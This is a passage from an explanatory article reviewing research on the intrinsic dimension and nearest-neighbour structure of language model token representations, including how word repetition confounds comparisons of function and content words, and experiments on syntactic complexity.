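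We can't tell from information imbalance which of these explanations is right, because it measures whether the neighbours have changed but doesn't identify the new ones. Researchers could test the explanations by recording which words replace the old neighbours of "the" and which words follow it in the text.

Vallisa and colleagues also compared the changes in neighbourhoods with the changes in dimension, and many of the correlations were significant. For masked models, they compared each layer with the last one, because neighbourhoods change too quickly at the start for the first layer to be a useful reference. For autoregressive models, they compared each layer with the first one, because the last layer mostly represents the next word. Still, using a different reference for each type of model makes the correlations weaker evidence of a shared mechanism.

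### Identifying function words from geometry alone

In a separate test, Vallisa and colleagues took 10,000 random tokens and recorded the dimension around each token and the change in its neighbours at every layer of all four models. They then trained a logistic regression classifier to distinguish determiners, pronouns and prepositions from nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs using only these measurements, without the words or their vectors.

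The classifier was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 59.3% when each token's measurements were shuffled. (The paper's text gives 0.878 as the F1 score, but its results table lists the F1 score as 0.830.) With measurements from only one model, accuracy was about 80 to 81%. When choosing among all seven parts of speech, the classifier was right 52.9% of the time with measurements from the four models and 17.1% with shuffled ones.

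The shuffled result is a weak baseline. The precision and recall in the table imply that about 37% of the tokens were function words, so always answering "content word" would be right about 63% of the time. The real classifier is still much more accurate than that.

Vallisa and colleagues conclude that the geometry encodes a token's grammatical role independently of which word it is. However, the measurements could also reflect how often the word occurs in the document. In a text of 800 words, "the" might occur 50 times and "economy" once. If occurrences of the same word lie close together, each "the" has many close neighbours, whereas "economy" has only other words around it. The classifier could then learn to detect repetition instead of grammatical role, because the most repeated words in English are mostly function words.

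Shuffling a token's measurements doesn't rule out repetition as the explanation. A better control would match function words with content words that occur equally often in the same document. If the classifier could still distinguish the two groups, repetition would not explain the result.

### How matching the vocabulary reversed a result

*Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, by Osman, Baroni and Macocco, shows that repetition can change the outcome of a comparison between word classes. The team cut each Wikipedia passage off after a noun or a preposition and estimated the dimension of the last-token vectors in Qwen3-8B, an autoregressive model. The noun vectors had a higher dimension than the preposition vectors at nearly every layer.

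But the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 different prepositions. Osman and colleagues repeated the comparison with 25 nouns and 25 prepositions, using 400 occurrences of each word, and this time prepositions had the higher dimension.

The reversal depends on whether a token's neighbours are the same word or different words. Suppose a sample of N tokens contains n different words, each occurring m = N/n times. If occurrences of the same word always lie closer to each other than to other words, a token's nearest m − 1 neighbours are occurrences of the same word, and the rest are other words.

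Osman and colleagues used GRIDE, which estimates dimension by comparing a token's distances to its kth and (k/2)th nearest neighbours. In what they call the local regime, k is smaller than m and both neighbours are the same word as the token, so the estimate describes how that word's vectors vary with context. In the global regime, k/2 is at least m and both neighbours are words other than the token's, so the estimate describes how the words of the vocabulary lie relative to one another. Between these regimes, the closer neighbour is the same word and the farther one is not, so the estimate mixes the two kinds of variation.

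The estimate therefore starts to leave the local regime when m = k. Replacing m with N/n gives the number of different words at which this happens:

n = N / k

For 10,000 tokens and k = 128, the transition starts at 10,000/128, or about 78 different words. It ends at about 156 words, when each word occurs 64 times. The table applies this to some of the samples that Osman and colleagues used:

| Different words | Occurrences of each | Minimum share of the 128 neighbours that are other words | What the estimate describes |
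|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400 | 0% | variation within a word |
| 50 | 200 | 0% | variation within a word |
| 100 | 100 | 23% | a mixture |
| 250 | 40 | 70% | variation between words |
| 2,500 | 4 | 98% | variation between words |

They tested the formula on eleven samples of 10,000 tokens, ranging from 10,000 occurrences of one noun to 10,000 different nouns, and at six values of k from 16 to 512. The transition began where the formula predicted, although the formula has no free parameters to fit to the data. A second estimator, seven other models, and a sample of mixed open-class words all gave the same result.

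Adding different nouns lowers the estimate in the local regime, perhaps because there are then fewer occurrences of each noun from which to measure how its vectors vary. In the global regime, it raises the estimate until the neighbourhoods consist almost entirely of different words, and then the curve levels off.

The formula also explains the original comparison of nouns and prepositions, which used k = 128. With 43 prepositions among 10,000 tokens, each occurs 233 times on average, so the estimate mostly reflects variation within a word. The average noun occurs fewer than four times, so the noun estimate reflects variation between words. The comparison was therefore between how much context changes a preposition and how varied the noun vocabulary is.

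In the matched comparison, both estimates describe variation within a word. The result means that a preposition's vectors vary in more ways across contexts than a noun's, which fits the low self-similarity that Ethayarajh found for function words. It doesn't mean that prepositions as a class spread over more dimensions than nouns. To compare the classes, one could take 43 nouns and 43 prepositions with equal frequencies and set k to 512, so that even the 256th neighbour would have to be an occurrence of a different word.

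### The share of neighbours that are the same word

The derivation assumes that occurrences of the same word cluster tightly. Osman and colleagues' neighbour counts support this for nouns in the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, but the share of same-word neighbours falls towards the output.

The late fall can produce a misleading peak. In a sample near the transition, other words enter the neighbourhoods towards the end of the network and the estimated dimension rises sharply, a rise that Osman and colleagues regard as an artefact. The broader peak in the middle layers appeared in both regimes, so the peak Cheng and colleagues found is unlikely to be just a product of their vocabulary.

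Distances between vectors reflect the individual word so strongly because the word affects a vector much more than its class does. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) separates the effects of the word, its class, and their combination. For parts of speech, the effects were 0.66 to 0.85 for the word, 0.10 to 0.25 for the combination, and 0.04 to 0.08 for the class.

The effect of word class grows with depth and lies along directions almost entirely separate from those of the individual word's effect. At the deepest layer, removing the class direction would leave more than 99% of the word's effect in place. A linear probe can therefore find the class easily, even though class has little influence on which vectors are nearest neighbours.

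### Which differences between word classes survive

Domenichelli and colleagues divided the tokens into groups before measuring them, so a noun's neighbours are presumably other nouns and a preposition's are other prepositions. If they used the two-neighbour estimate from the talk (k = 2), both of a token's neighbours can be occurrences of the same word, provided that word occurs at least three times. Common function words easily occur that often, but many nouns in a treebank occur only once or twice. The estimate for function words would then largely reflect distances between occurrences of the same word, while the estimate for nouns would largely reflect distances between different words.

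Vocabulary size also affects isotropy and linear dimension, even though these measures don't depend on neighbours. The average vectors of 40 prepositions span at most 39 directions, whereas those of several thousand nouns could span all 768. Any further directions in the preposition group must come from context. Osman and colleagues point out that Domenichelli and colleagues mentioned the difference in lexical diversity but didn't control for it.

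In ordinary text, open-class words may well occupy more dimensions than function words. The experiment doesn't show that grammar is the reason, because the larger vocabulary of open-class words could be enough to explain the difference. The comparison of long and short tokens has the same problem, since short words tend to repeat more. The difference between BERT and GPT-2 is more reliable because both models processed the same treebank.

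Vallisa and colleagues drew neighbours from all the tokens in a document, but this doesn't remove the effect of repeated words. A "the" in a text of 1,200 words still has dozens of other occurrences nearby, while most nouns have few or none. The order in which the classes peak could therefore partly reflect the depth at which repeated words stop being each other's nearest neighbours. This might explain the later peaks for pronouns and determiners in Llama, but checking would require measuring the share of same-word neighbours at each layer.

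Repetition also affects the results on changing neighbourhoods, but only by making neighbourhoods look more preserved. Suppose "the" occurs 60 times among 1,200 tokens, and its nearest neighbour at each layer is another "the" chosen at random. That neighbour's average rank at another layer is about 30. Dividing this rank by half the number of tokens gives an information imbalance of 30/600, or 0.05, so the neighbourhood appears almost perfectly preserved.

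Repetition alone would therefore make function words look stable, as they do in the masked models. In the autoregressive models, function words had the least stable neighbourhoods despite their repetition, so this result is harder to dismiss as an effect of repetition. The contrast between masked and autoregressive models is also more reliable than the contrast between word classes, because all four models processed the same documents.

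The instability of function words is surprising because nouns in Qwen3-8B kept other occurrences of the same word as neighbours until the late layers. Both results could hold if "the" and "of" start mixing with other words earlier than nouns do. This remains to be tested, since Osman and colleagues reported the share of same-word neighbours only for nouns.

The best evidence that function words follow their own path comes from another experiment by Vallisa and colleagues on the two masked models. They averaged the vectors of the function words in each of 928 medical abstracts from 15 specialties, and at every layer trained a classifier to identify the specialty from this average. They did the same for content words.

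Content words predicted an abstract's specialty well from the first layers, as expected given terms like "tumour". Function words were far less accurate at first, but around layer 19 of both models their accuracy rose steeply, almost to the level of content words. The word "the" has no connection with oncology, so its vector must have acquired this information through attention. Repetition can't explain the rise, because the same words occur equally often at every layer.

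In these abstracts, function words tended to be most informative at the layers where their estimated dimension was lowest. Vallisa and colleagues suggest that the dimension collapses when the model resolves how the function word relates to the phrase around it. An abstract's topic is a poor test of that idea, because a vector could encode the topic without representing any grammatical relation.

### Same words, different sentence structure

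A more direct way to separate grammar from vocabulary is to change a sentence's structure while keeping nearly all its words. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this with six autoregressive models of 7 to 14 billion parameters in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*. They used sentences that linguists regard as simple or complex and estimated the intrinsic dimension of the last token's vectors from each vector's two nearest neighbours.

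For each model, they first located the peak in estimated dimension for ordinary Wikipedia text, then used it as a landmark:

| Contrast | Simpler version | More complex version | Where the complex version has the higher dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination and subordination | "Mary is dreaming and the driver is sliding" | "Mary is dreaming that the driver is sliding" | from around the peak to the last layers |
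| Right-branching and centre-embedding | "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting" | "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" | mostly before the peak |
| Clear and ambiguous attachment | "The boy of the mother who gave birth got cold" | "The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold" | at most depths, by a small margin |

In the last row, "who gave birth" must describe the mother, because a boy can't give birth. In the ambiguous version, it could describe either the friend or the mother.

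Both versions of each sentence end in the same word, so the problem with nouns and prepositions doesn't arise. Each estimate uses 10,000 sentences, and the sentences with "and" or "that" end in one of 65 verbs, so each verb occurs about 150 times. That is far more than enough to keep an estimate from two neighbours in the local regime. A higher dimension means the vectors for "sliding" vary in more ways when the verb is in a subordinate clause.

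The gap in dimension between coordinated and subordinated sentences depended on the number of clauses. The main test used four, which put the last verb three levels deep in the subordinated version. With three clauses the gap was usually smaller, and with two it was very small or absent. Replacing "and" with "or" raised the dimension in five of the six models, but sentences with "that" still had a higher dimension.

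With centre-embedding, by contrast, the complex version had the higher dimension only before the peak. Afterwards the curves merged, and in four of the six models the simpler version then had the higher dimension. Baroni and colleagues suggest that this reversal occurs because "waiting" is inside the relative clause in the supposedly simpler right-branching sentence but in the main clause in the centre-embedded one. If nesting raises the dimension in later layers, the right-branching sentence should have the higher dimension there.

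The explanation predicts that sentences where the relative clause comes earlier, such as "The politicians that were waiting advised the potters", won't have a high dimension after the peak, and they didn't. But these sentences end in a noun instead of a verb, so the last words no longer match in this comparison.

Baroni and colleagues interpret the early gap for centre-embedding as a sign that the model is matching the subject with its distant verb, and the later gap for subordination as a sign that it is building nested structure. Unfamiliarity might also contribute, since the complex versions were less predictable to all six models on average, and writers rarely nest four clauses with "that". But unfamiliarity alone wouldn't easily explain why the gaps appear at different depths.

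### Similarity and pruning as further checks

Baroni and colleagues next paired each coordinated sentence with its subordinated version and measured the information imbalance between the two sets at every layer. It stayed below about 0.1, so the two sets had very similar neighbourhoods. For comparison, active and passive versions of the same sentence scored close to 0, and unrelated sentences scored around 1.

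In five of the six models, the imbalance became asymmetric just before or during the peak, with subordinated sentences predicting the neighbourhoods of coordinated ones better than the reverse. This makes sense because "Mary is dreaming that the driver is sliding" describes the same two activities as the version with "and" but also specifies what Mary is dreaming. Centre-embedded and right-branching sentences, which describe the same events, showed no asymmetry.

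The asymmetry isn't fully independent of the dimension estimates, since a cloud that varies in more ways will often predict a simpler cloud better than the simpler one predicts it. But with the asymmetry, subordination seems to add variation to an arrangement that both versions share, while a higher dimension alone could also come from a completely different arrangement.

As a final check, Baroni and colleagues removed one layer at a time, passed the previous layer's output directly to the next, and counted how often the model still predicted the same next token. Removing a layer tended to change the prediction more often for subordinated sentences than for coordinated ones. In four models, removing layers around the peak was especially disruptive. In Qwen the most sensitive layers came just after the peak, and in Gemma the disruption was greater for coordinated sentences. The other two contrasts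 showed no comparable differences.

A model's top prediction can change easily when several tokens are almost equally likely, so they also measured the change in the whole set of predicted probabilities. The results were similar. The layers around the peak therefore affect how most of these models handle subordinated sentences. But removing a layer removes everything it contributes, so the experiment can't show that the predictions changed because the model lost its analysis of the nested clauses.
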